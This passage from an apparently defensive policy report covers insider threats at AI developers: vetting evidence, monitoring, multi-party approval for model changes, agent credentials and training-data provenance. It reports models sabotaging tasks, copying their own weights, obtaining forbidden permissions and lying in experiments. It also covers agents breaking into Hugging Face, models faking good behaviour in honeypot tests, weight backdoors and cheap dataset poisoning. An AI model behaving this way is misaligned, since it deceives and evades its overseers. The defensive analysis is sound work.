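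The council concluded that the test was too inaccurate for screening, and that a failed test should at most trigger an investigation. The US Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Federal law bars most private employers in the US from screening staff with a polygraph, but the same arithmetic applies to any interview, questionnaire or software that scores people for disloyalty.

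### Spies who had passed vetting

Governments have vetted people for much longer than AI companies have. PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre founded in 1986, collects public information on Americans who spied or tried to. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002), by PERSEREC researchers Herbig and Wiskoff, analysed 150 cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) extended the collection to 209 cases.

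| Began spying | Offenders | Held a clearance at the start | Held none | Aged 40 or over at the start | Spied for five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 16 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 34 | 12 |
| Total | 209 | 138 | 62 | 68 | 56 |

The clearance status of the other nine is unknown. About two-thirds of the offenders, then, had already passed vetting when they began to spy. People need access to secrets before they can sell them, and the government gives that access mainly to people it has cleared, so this share is not the rate at which vetting fails. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many cleared people stayed loyal and how many would-be spies vetting rejected or deterred, neither of which can be worked out from the 138 cases.

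Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few people applied for access intending to spy. Most turned later, and half of the most recent group in Herbig's later study were at least 40 when they began, though age is only a rough guide to how long someone had held a job. At least six of the spies in the earlier study went through screening again while spying and kept their clearances.

Herbig and Wiskoff report that 80% of the spies they studied had shown at least one of the problems listed in the government's guidelines for judging applicants. That matches the 80% in the opening example, but there is no equivalent of the 5%. Herbig and Wiskoff acknowledge that these problems cannot predict espionage by themselves, because so many loyal people have debts or drink too much. Hindsight may also inflate the 80%, since reporters and investigators search a spy's past much harder than anyone else's.

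A quarter of the spies had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began spying. If 5% of the company's 2,000 staff have such a crisis in a given year, treating them all as suspects would cast suspicion on about 100 loyal people and have only a one-in-four chance of flagging each disloyal person. The company could use the information better, and without accusing anyone, by offering everyone who has a crisis time off and someone to talk to.

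The studies also offer some evidence on whether to restrict staff by nationality. Naturalised citizens made up 17% of the 150 spies but 3.8% of the US population, which is close to the fivefold difference in risk that the earlier example assumed for foreign nationals. But the 17% should be compared with the share of naturalised citizens among people who had access to secrets, which may be different from their share of the population. The 17% could also be too high if counter-intelligence officers looked harder for spies among naturalised citizens. A rule against hiring naturalised citizens would also have missed the other 83% of the spies.

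Herbig is encouraged that a smaller share of recent offenders spied for five years or more, 18% in the latest group compared with 37% in the first. Some of that fall is probably an artefact, because the collection leaves out anyone who started in, for example, 2008 and is still spying undetected, and long careers are the most likely to be missing.

Even the polygraph has a mixed record among these cases. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, failed a routine test in October 1995, which led to surveillance and his arrest a year later. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, took practice polygraphs with Cuban intelligence officers in 1985 and reported to Cuba for 17 years.

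Vetting also examines one person at a time. Of the 62 offenders without a clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had current access to classified information, sometimes a spouse.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The Justice Department blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for about twenty years at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case against him never went to trial. A National Academies committee found in 2011 that it was impossible to determine where the spores came from using the scientific evidence alone.

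If the department was right, the attacker was a trusted specialist whom the FBI had asked to help analyse the letters. Part of the case against him relied on the laboratory's entry records, which showed him working late at night shortly before the attacks. Those records already existed, but they were of little use until investigators had a crime to connect them with.

After the case, the National Research Council noted in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) that people accused or convicted in several major terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. The Council also considered how laboratories might monitor staff after screening. Under US rules at the time, each approval of a scientist's access lasted five years.

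The government also asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, about personnel reliability programmes, which the US armed forces use for people who handle nuclear weapons. These programmes combine background checks with medical and psychological assessment, drug tests and a duty on supervisors to report changes in behaviour. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the board advised against a new national programme of this kind for laboratories because it saw too little evidence that one would reduce the insider threat enough to justify the burden. It had warned in its draft that an overly burdensome programme could drive away responsible researchers whom the country needed, though weak security would leave the country exposed.

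This was expert judgement, not measurement, and some of the experts came from the profession that the programmes would have burdened. A lack of evidence that reliability programmes work also doesn't show that they fail. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, the board's follow-up report asked institutions to assess the effectiveness and unintended consequences of any measures they introduced. AI companies could do the same from the start.

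Better evidence will be hard to get. To measure what vetting achieves, an employer would have to give sensitive access to a random group of unvetted people, which no sensible employer would do. The employer would also have to find out who was disloyal among both the vetted and the unvetted, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Watching people who already have access

Most known spies turned after they were hired, so it makes sense to keep checking staff, which continuous vetting does with automated searches. A government system compares the names of cleared staff with criminal, financial and travel records, and alerts an investigator when, for example, the police arrest one of them. This is quick, but it finds only what leaves a record, so it would miss a grudge against a team leader. There appear to be no published figures for how many disloyal people continuous vetting has caught or missed.

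Behavioural monitoring tracks what people do at work, such as which files they open, when they log in and how much they copy. Software learns what is normal for each person and flags departures from it. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells such software, told the Wall Street Journal (in a story carried by Mint) that employers traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust what they do, which misses threats that develop later. PERSEREC's cases support his point that threats develop later, but they don't show that such software would have caught the spies.

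False alarms also add up when software checks people every day. Suppose a monitoring system wrongly flags each loyal employee on one working day in a thousand. With 2,000 staff and 250 working days, that makes about 500 false alarms a year, and if they fall at random, more than a fifth of the staff will trigger at least one. The security team will soon learn to close alerts quickly. A patient insider can also avoid alerts by staying within their normal pattern of behaviour.

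Monitoring has one advantage over the polygraph, which is that a reviewer can check an alert about a changed file by opening the file and seeing what changed. The National Research Council noted that doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but that no such test existed for people who failed a polygraph. Monitoring changes to data, code and weights is therefore better than monitoring moods, private messages or hours of work. The follow-up check is weakest for training data, because a reviewer may inspect a poisoned example and see nothing wrong.

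Many important reports come from colleagues. Herbig and Wiskoff found that co-workers' reports had led to the capture of some spies, and that reluctance to report had let others continue. People are more likely to report a colleague, or to disclose that they are being blackmailed, if the usual result is a quiet conversation rather than a dismissal.

When a concern looks serious, the company has to decide whether to revoke the person's access. Revoking it means disabling their own accounts and any shared keys, automated accounts and running jobs they control. Doing this early limits the damage if the suspicion is correct, but most suspicions are false, so the company should be able to suspend access without an accusation, keep the person on full pay, and restore access afterwards. Revocation doesn't undo earlier changes, so someone also has to review what the person altered, perhaps over years,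 and decide which checkpoints to trust.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from disloyal insiders, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. They quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said that the security standard it was then working to did not cover sophisticated insiders. They want developers to tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each level of access and how many the company has flagged, as far as privacy law allows. Those counts would be useful, but a low number of flagged staff could mean either that few staff are disloyal or that the company is bad at detecting those who are.

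### What happened to the government's files

Hackers took background investigation files on about 22 million people, along with millions of fingerprints, from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in a breach discovered in 2015. By the government's count, 1.8 million of those people were spouses and others who had never applied for a clearance.

In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey, a former member of Anthropic's security team, attributes the theft to Chinese state hackers and says the records could be used to identify CIA officers as well as for blackmail. The CIA kept its records elsewhere, so an American diplomat who should have had a file at OPM but did not was probably a CIA officer. He says the US had to withdraw a number of officers from their posts. His account is second-hand, but the reasoning shows how a stolen vetting database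 can expose even people who aren't in it.

An AI company that uses a similar questionnaire will probably protect the answers less well. It can give the full form to fewer people, store the answers on a separate system and, if the law allows, delete them once the decision is final and the time for appeal has passed. It mostly needs to keep the decision, its date and the list of approved actions. The company should also vet anyone who can read the files. A monitoring archive of private messages and search histories needs the same precautions.

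False alarms can also damage trust. The National Research Council warned that agencies could lose skilled people who were falsely flagged or feared they would be. Skilled people at an AI company can usually find another job within weeks.

### Two cases at AI companies

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. Prosecutors said he joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022. They said he pasted the material into a notes program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. They also said a colleague scanned his badge at the office door while he was in China, so the badge records wrongly showed him at work. If he had no plans to steal in 2019,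 vetting him then would have found nothing.

In the second case, which is unproven, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that on 28 September he hid a recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI staff found it two days later. RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, which draws on the BBC, reports that the company used its own AI models to identify him, and that prosecutors say cameras recorded him returning to the room on 5 October. OpenAI has dismissed him and, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*, found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

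Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* gave his next court date as 17 November. His lawyer has stressed that prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. However, Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that prosecutors arguing against bail alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for an AI venture. The court refused bail. His lawyers said that the electronic devices found in his home monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

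Alfozan has been a permanent resident since 2020, so US export rules would not have treated him as a foreign person. A review of his foreign contacts would have turned up 20 trips to Saudi Arabia in five years, but an engineer with family there might well travel that often. Whoever planted the recorder, the discovery began with an object behind a television, not a personnel check.

Both cases concern secrets, as do nearly all of PERSEREC's, but the lesson about timing probably carries over to tampering. According to prosecutors, Ding turned disloyal about three years after Google hired him, and ByteDance's intern had been there about as long before the alleged sabotage. Both already had legitimate access. Breadth of access also matters in both kinds of case. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated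 to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its shared repository does not hold the model weights.

Methods for detecting theft work less well against tampering. A thief has to get the material out of the building or off the network, and companies watch for large uploads and unknown devices. Someone who tampers with a model can do everything inside the systems they normally use, and the change may look like routine work. Tampering is easier to investigate in one respect, because the altered file stays with the company, which can examine it later.

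### The case for vetting anyway

Defenders of vetting can argue that most of its value may lie in deterring people from trying, which this evidence doesn't measure. Herbig and Wiskoff found that few spies applied for access intending to spy, which could mean that vetting deters such people or that they were always rare. The National Research Council harshly criticized the polygraph's accuracy but thought the test probably had some use in deterring violations and prompting admissions. That use depends on employees believing that the test works. The council also warned that a security team that believes this too may neglect other precautions.

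Vetting probably removes some easy recruits as well. Many of the spies PERSEREC studied were not very good at spying. The authorities intercepted a quarter of them before they passed on anything, and almost half were never paid. An ordinary check of finances and history might catch people like that. A foreign service that cannot use them has to find someone with a clean record or fabricate a convincing one, and both take time.

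In a simple model, an intelligence service approaches staff one after another. Each approach has a 5% chance of recruiting the person and a 20% chance that the person reports it, which puts the company on guard and ends the attempt. The service then has a 20% chance (5/25) of recruiting someone before anyone reports it. If vetting removes half of the people who would have agreed, that chance falls to about 11%. Persuading twice as many staff to report an approach has the same effect and is probably cheaper. OpenAI already trains employees for this, with scenarios such as a friendly stranger at a playground who asks about their work and turns out to be a spy.

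These percentages are invented, and the model covers only recruitment. Around 58% of the offenders in Herbig's collection volunteered, so their colleagues had no recruitment approach to report.

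## Requiring several people to approve a change, including changes made by AI agents

Vetting can miss a disloyal person, and it cannot stop an intruder with a stolen account. A developer can reduce both risks by ensuring that no single account can change a model. Under multi-party approval, the system that stores the data, code or weights blocks a sensitive action until two or more authorised people approve it. The block has to be automatic because people can bypass a review process, as someone did in May 2025 with xAI's existing process for Grok's instructions.

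### Turning a certificate into a permission

A certificate lists what someone may do, but machines need a way to enforce it. The company therefore gives the certified person a hardware security key, a small device that holds a private key. The private key is a secret number that produces digital signatures. It never leaves the device, so an intruder on the person's laptop cannot copy it, and someone who steals only the person's password cannot sign as them. The company stores the person's name and approved actions with the matching public key, which any computer can use to check the signatures.

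When the engineer starts work, they log in with the device, and a server issues a credential that lasts perhaps an hour and covers only the approved actions. If the approval has lapsed or the security team has suspended it, the server issues no new credential, and the previous one soon expires. A permanent password or access token would keep working until somebody cancelled it.

The engineer then signs a hash of the exact files in each change, and every approver signs the same hash. If someone edits the change after approval, the signatures no longer match it. Finally, the storage system checks the signatures against its rule and rejects the change if any required signature is missing. For post-training data, the rule might require signatures from the author and two other people whose certificates cover that dataset.

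An administrator who can write directly to the disks or edit the approval rule can bypass the approval requirement. Changing the rule or adding someone to the list of approvers should therefore require at least as many approvals as the most sensitive action the rule covers. A signature also proves only that someone used the signing device. If malware has taken over an approver's laptop, the screen could show a harmless change while the device signs a different one. For the most sensitive changes, it is worth giving approvers a separate machine used only for approvals.

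### How many approvals, and from how large a group

Engineers call these "k of n" rules, meaning that an action needs k approvals from a group of n people. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any given approver, through disloyalty, blackmail or a stolen account. If two approvers are independent, the chance that the attacker controls both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Requiring more approvals makes collusion harder but increases the chance that too few people are available to approve a change. Enlarging the group has the opposite effects. The table assumes that each person is also unavailable 10% of the time.

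| Rule | Chance that the attacker controls enough people | Chance that too few people are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 36 |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 480 million | 1 in 39 |
| 2 of 200 | About 3 in 5 | Practically zero |

A company that lets any engineer approve any other engineer's work is using the rule in the last row. This rule is very convenient, but with 200 engineers, an attacker could probably use two accounts, one to make a change and the other to approve it. The calculation assumes that compromised people work together, which holds if one intruder controls two stolen accounts but not if two employees have separate grudges.

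The more serious weakness is the assumption that approvers are independent. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that a single cause compromises both approvers, such as a manager who can pressure them or a break-in at their login system. The chance that both fail rises to 0.002 + (0.998 × 0.0001), or about 1 in 480. Adding a third approver exposed to the same cause lowers the chance of joint failure only to about 1 in 500, although three independent approvers would fail together once in a million. Keeping two approvers but halving the shared risk would lower the chance to about 1 in 900. A developer should therefore look for approvers with different managers and login systems before requiring more approvals.

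### How the internet guards its root key

The best-documented working example comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which finds the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. Each key depends on the signature of a higher one, up to a single root key. Someone who controlled that key could make forged answers look genuine.

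IANA, which coordinates the internet's names and numbers, uses the root key only at formal ceremonies. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, there are usually four a year, and participants in a typical one sign the working keys that will protect the DNS root for three months. The root key stays inside hardware security modules, which never connect to a network and can destroy the key if somebody tampers with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

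Much of the control rests with 21 volunteers from outside the organisation, called Trusted Community Representatives. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, who attend ceremonies. The other seven hold smart cards that can decrypt a backup of the key after a catastrophe. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, candidates should have integrity, sound judgement and an understanding of the DNS, and IANA aims to select people from different regions and cultures. Nobody from the organisations that manage the root may apply. Candidates submit a statement of interest and pass a background check, and IANA publishes the names and countries of those it selects. It can retire an officer after five years, but normally replaces only one per ceremony for this reason, so that experienced people remain.

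IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains that each module has seven smart cards and needs three of them to work. Two staff members open two safes, one containing the modules and the other containing the credentials that activate them. Each officer's deposit box inside the credentials safe needs two keys, one held by the officer and the other by the staff member running the ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) bars that staff member from entering the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness. These rules prevent either the staff or the officers from using the key alone.

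IANA also invites more than three officers to each ceremony in case a flight is late, according to *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets a higher threshold of five out of seven for one recovery procedure. These arrangements were not enough when the pandemic stopped most travel in April 2020. Several officers sent their deposit-box keys to IANA's staff, who carried out the ceremony while the officers watched online. The staff signed nine months' worth of keys to avoid having to repeat the ceremony soon. This was sensible, but it made the separation between staff and officers much weaker that day.

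Outsiders can check much of what happens at a root zone key signing ceremony. According to Filip's *Root Zone KSK ceremony* (2023), the organisers record every ceremony on video. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists external auditors and occasional guests among the people in the room. An unofficial copy of IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page offers the scripts, audit logs, photographs and independent audit reports for download. A sceptic can compare the recording with the script step by step and verify the resulting signatures independently, but has to rely on the logs and the auditors for what happens to the equipment between ceremonies.

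IANA still vets everyone involved. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2022) warns that neglecting personnel security would "jeopardize multi-person control", and it requires checks on criminal history, finances and references at least every five years. Where national law prevents some of these checks, IANA may accept professional references alongside a signed declaration. That would be a weak basis for trusting one person with the whole key, but it is more reasonable when that person can do nothing without two fellow officers and several members of staff. An AI developer could apply the same reasoning to an engineer whose foreign records it cannot check.

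### What changes when there are hundreds of changes a day

A root-key ceremony takes three or four hours, which is too long to repeat for every code change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose 802 developers submitted 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 7,000 a month. An AI developer would also have to control changes to datasets, training settings and checkpoints, which this figure leaves out.

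The approvers also have a harder job than a cryptographic officer, who confirms that people followed a script and that the module signed the expected keys. Someone who approves 50,000 new training examples has to decide whether they are good, but can read only a few of them. And an AI company cannot invite the public to watch, because its data and code are commercial secrets.

Developers can keep approval practical by saving the strictest rules for a few actions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party approval for deploying a model, modifying a training dataset and updating the data filters. For each deployment, they also want a log of who approved it, what tests the developer ran and how the model should behave. A company could hold something close to a ceremony a few times a year to authorise a major release or change the approval rules themselves. For data that arrives continuously,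 people can approve the program that collects and filters it, while the system records what that program produces.

An attacker will try to use the least strict approval route, for example by describing a change that weakens a filter as routine code cleanup. The system should therefore set the number of required approvals based on which files a change touches, and ignore the author's description.

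### The trusted maintainer of xz

Approval can fail because the approver is the attacker. The clearest case is the attack on xz Utils, a free compression program included in many Linux systems. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow, and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and started publishing releases.

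The releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular private key run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, before the new version had reached most widely used systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

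Signed changes would not have prevented the XZ Utils backdoor, since Jia Tan was entitled to sign the releases. Requiring proof of identity might have stopped someone using a fake identity, but an intelligence service could have sent someone with a real one. The background checks that AI companies use would have found little to object to in someone with three years of good work.

A second approver might have helped, but only by checking the package that users downloaded. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in binary files that looked like ordinary compressed test data. The instructions that unpacked it were in the download package but not in the public source code, so someone who carefully reviewed the source would have approved something different from what users received. This is why Banerjee and Aarne want an independent check that the deployed model matches the checkpoint people authorised.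 Test files like these, and poisoned training data, are harder to check than whether two versions match.

### What honest reviewers miss

In an online experiment described in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review code that failed to check what users type in, a common and well-understood security flaw. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience. Even after being warned that the code contained the flaw, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) failed to find it.

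This changes the earlier arithmetic, because a disloyal author doesn't need a disloyal approver if an honest one will miss the flaw. With a 1% chance that the author is compromised and a 41% chance that the reviewer misses the flaw, a bad change gets through about once in 240 cases, compared with once in 10,000 if the two had to collude. A second honest reviewer would help less than multiplying the probabilities suggests, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for others too.

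The 41% figure is a rough guide at best. Professionals reviewing their own company's code, with their reputations at stake, might do better than volunteers on the internet. But real approvers get no warning, and a saboteur would choose something more obscure than a textbook mistake.

In *Less is More* (2022), an experiment with 150 participants, Braz and other colleagues reported that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a flaw. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. An AI developer can easily ask its approvers to look for deliberate sabotage. It can also plant harmless flaws in its own code from time to time and measure how often its own approvers miss them.

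### Executives who can override the rule

Most companies need a way to act in an emergency without the usual approvals, and senior people usually control it. If a chief executive can order an engineer to switch off the approval rule, the rule binds everyone except the person with the most power to misuse a model.

Any one of several senior people could be allowed to halt a training run or withdraw a model, since a wrongful halt mostly causes delay. But starting something, such as deploying a new checkpoint without the usual tests, should always need several approvals. In a real emergency, the company can accept fewer, provided that the system alerts everyone on the approval list and the permission expires within hours.

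The approvers must also be able to say no. Three vice-presidents who report to the same chief executive face the same pressure, so by the earlier figures they provide barely more protection than two. IANA avoids this problem by barring its own staff from serving as officers. An AI developer could give one of the required keys to a board member or outside trustee whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, and require that key for any change to the approval rule.

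However, an outsider with a key can delay a release for bad reasons. They may also not understand what they are signing, so they will need a technical adviser, preferably one the chief executive didn't choose. An executive with enough money and loyal staff could also train another model on separate machines. The outside key would then matter only if users' systems refused models without the proper signature.

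### When AI agents write the code

The rules so far assume that a person makes each change, which is no longer usual at the leading laboratories. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the 26% is based on ratings by its own models. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

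None of these numbers measures how much of the code a person read before it went into use. The company that He and colleagues studied gives some idea of what may be happening. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer using AI, and the company reached it ten months later. By then, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The total number had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

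| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones, which they interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because engineers reverse changes that visibly break something, and a saboteur would try not to break anything. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but counting approvals does not distinguish this from a quick click. About half of this company's pull requests had only approvals without comments.

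Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Among those who could compare, 47% said that they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often since AI-written code arrived, and 19% said this happened less often. Over half felt more mentally drained by review. Almost half said that developers submitting code were more often unable to explain or justify their own changes. Only 9% of the people contacted gave usable answers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

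Most respondents thought an AI assistant made their reviews faster and better, but those who used one had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect this is because overloaded people turn to AI. The developers found AI assistants more useful when the organisation supported reviewers properly and made people submitting changes do more checking before asking for a review.

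One interviewee complained that he now had to treat every change as if an intern had written it, whereas he used to review reliable colleagues' work less rigorously. After the xz backdoor, this sounds like good practice, but a company can't review every change that rigorously. It should decide openly which changes a person must read closely, and keep that list short enough that reviewers actually do it.

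### Vetting something that has no past

Most of what an investigator checks in a person, such as debts, relatives abroad and former employers, has no equivalent in an AI model. Some parts of vetting have a rough counterpart.

| Check on a person | Nearest equivalent for a model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | A hash of the weights | Thousands of copies can act at once under different accounts |
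| Work history and referees | Logs of earlier tasks | A newly trained version has no record of its own |
| Finances and foreign contacts | Records of who trained it, and on what data | Those people may have tampered with it without leaving a trace |
| Interview | Tests in staged situations | The model may recognise the test and behave well |
| Fear of prison or dismissal | None | There is no reliable way to deter it |

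In some ways a model is easier to check than an employee. A developer can put it through the same staged situation a thousand times with small variations, record everything it does at work, and withdraw its access in seconds without treating anyone unfairly. But if the developer finds a fault in one copy, it has to assume that every other copy has it too.

Delaney and colleagues suggest asking whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Arguments that it lacks the means will weaken as models improve. Evidence about motive can come from "honeypot" tests, which give a model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave, but models sometimes fake good behaviour. A developer can control opportunity most directly, as long as it keeps testing the limits it sets. In the long run, Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most, because relying only on outside controls to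 restrain a powerful misaligned model would be fragile.

### Are misaligned models a new kind of insider?

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat models in sensitive work as potential insiders. It is mainly about US government agencies. Under the standard definitions, an insider has authorised access and does harm with it, intentionally or not. Models now have such access, including on classified military networks. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights, secretly obtained forbidden permissions and lied about what they had done. Existing insider programmes mostly cover "persons" or "personnel", so nobody is responsible for watching the models. The memo recommends adversarial testing before deployment, continuous monitoring, and controls that would prevent harm even from a model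 that got past both.

The point about access is hard to dispute, and it applies even more strongly inside an AI company, where a model can change the training of its successor. The claim about behaviour is less well supported, because most of the evidence comes from situations that researchers built to provoke the behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave the same way once deployed. Pistillo and Stix also work for Apollo Research, which does this kind of testing, so they have some interest in recommending it.

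A real intrusion has since weakened the objection about artificial experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion grew out of a test of hacking ability, though, so it is weaker evidence about agents doing routine coding.

The memo goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. If unintended harm is enough to make something an insider, a faulty backup script with access to the right disks is one too. A model differs from the script because it may choose a harmful action and hide it. It also differs from a person in ways that affect which precautions work: deterrence does not work, one fault can appear in every copy, and a background check has almost nothing to examine. The recommendation to include models in insider programmes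 is still sound, but copying the human programme would not be enough. The main protection has to come from restricting what each agent can do.

### Accounts, permissions and sponsors for agents

Letting a coding agent use an engineer's login is the simplest way to run it, but the agent can then do everything the engineer can, and the logs cannot show which of them made a change. If each agent has its own identity, the logs can show which changes it made, and the security team can cut off its access without locking out the engineer. An agent's credential can also be much narrower than a person's, covering a single task and expiring when the task ends. For example, an agent fixing a bug in the evaluation code does not need write access to the training data.

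Each agent also needs a named human sponsor who is certified for the work and answers for the result. Neither the agent nor any agents it starts should ever have permissions that the sponsor lacks. Otherwise, an engineer without access to the data filters could get it by asking an agent. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether models can increase their own access and how much of their code enters production without human review.

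A sponsor must not count as an independent approver of their own agent's work. If the agent submits a change and the sponsor approves it, the log shows two identities, but an attacker who controls the sponsor controls both, and the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 back to 1 in 100. Sponsorship also becomes a formality when one person is running fifty agents. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he had become "just a pass through" between his colleagues and their models. A limit on the number of agents per sponsor would be unpopular, but without one, sponsors are held responsible for agents they can't properly supervise.

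The same problem appears when a model reviews code written by another copy of itself. A backdoor or secret loyalty in the weights would affect both the author and the reviewer, so the review adds little protection against it, even if it catches many ordinary bugs. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government users buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work, and an AI company could choose its automated reviewers in the same way. Those models could still share a problem with a common source, because competing models learn from much of the same public text. For changes to training data, filters and the approval rules, at least two of the required approvals should come from people who have read the change.

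## Protecting the training data

Someone who approves a change to a training dataset can read only a small part of the data, so the developer also needs controls for the rest. Hashes and locked storage can show that the data hasn't changed since it arrived. Checking that it was clean when it arrived is harder and depends mostly on filters.

### From the source to the training job

Record-keeping starts when the data is collected. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record a stable address and the time of collection for each web page, and the name of the model for any AI-written text. The developer should also keep its own copy, because the content at a web address can change. LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images, lists the images' addresses and leaves users to download them. Someone who takes over one of those addresses can replace the image after the dataset's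 makers have checked it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, about 40,000 images, at roughly $60.

A hash recorded when the makers checked the image would expose the replacement. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing the files.

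For a dataset of a million files, the developer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and hashes the manifest. That last hash identifies the whole dataset, and the manifest shows which files have changed. Anyone who can edit both a file and the manifest can defeat the check, so the approvers should sign the manifest's hash, and the developer should keep the signed hash on a system that the data engineers can't write to.

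Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining it with regular re-hashing and with backups in distant locations, from which the developer can restore damaged files. With write-once storage, engineers who clean the data have to save a new version alongside the original. The developer will need an approved exception for any data it must delete by law.

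Each cleaning step also needs a log entry with the hash of the input, the program and its settings, the hash of the output, and the name of whoever ran it. Most filtering and deduplication can be repeated exactly, unlike most training runs, so an auditor can rerun a step and compare the hashes. If every step is in the log, an engineer cannot add extra documents without leaving a change that the log does not explain. For this reason, Forethought, a research organisation, includes tamper-proof tracking of all training data in the "Plan A" of its *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*.

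| Step | Control | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Source, time and hash recorded on arrival | Text that was poisoned at the source |
| Storage | Write-once files, re-hashing, distant copies | Anything that was bad when stored |
| Cleaning and filtering | Log of every transformation, approval for changes to filters | Poison that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Loading | The training job rejects a dataset without a signed manifest | Tampering by someone who controls the training machines |

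### How much poison a backdoor needs

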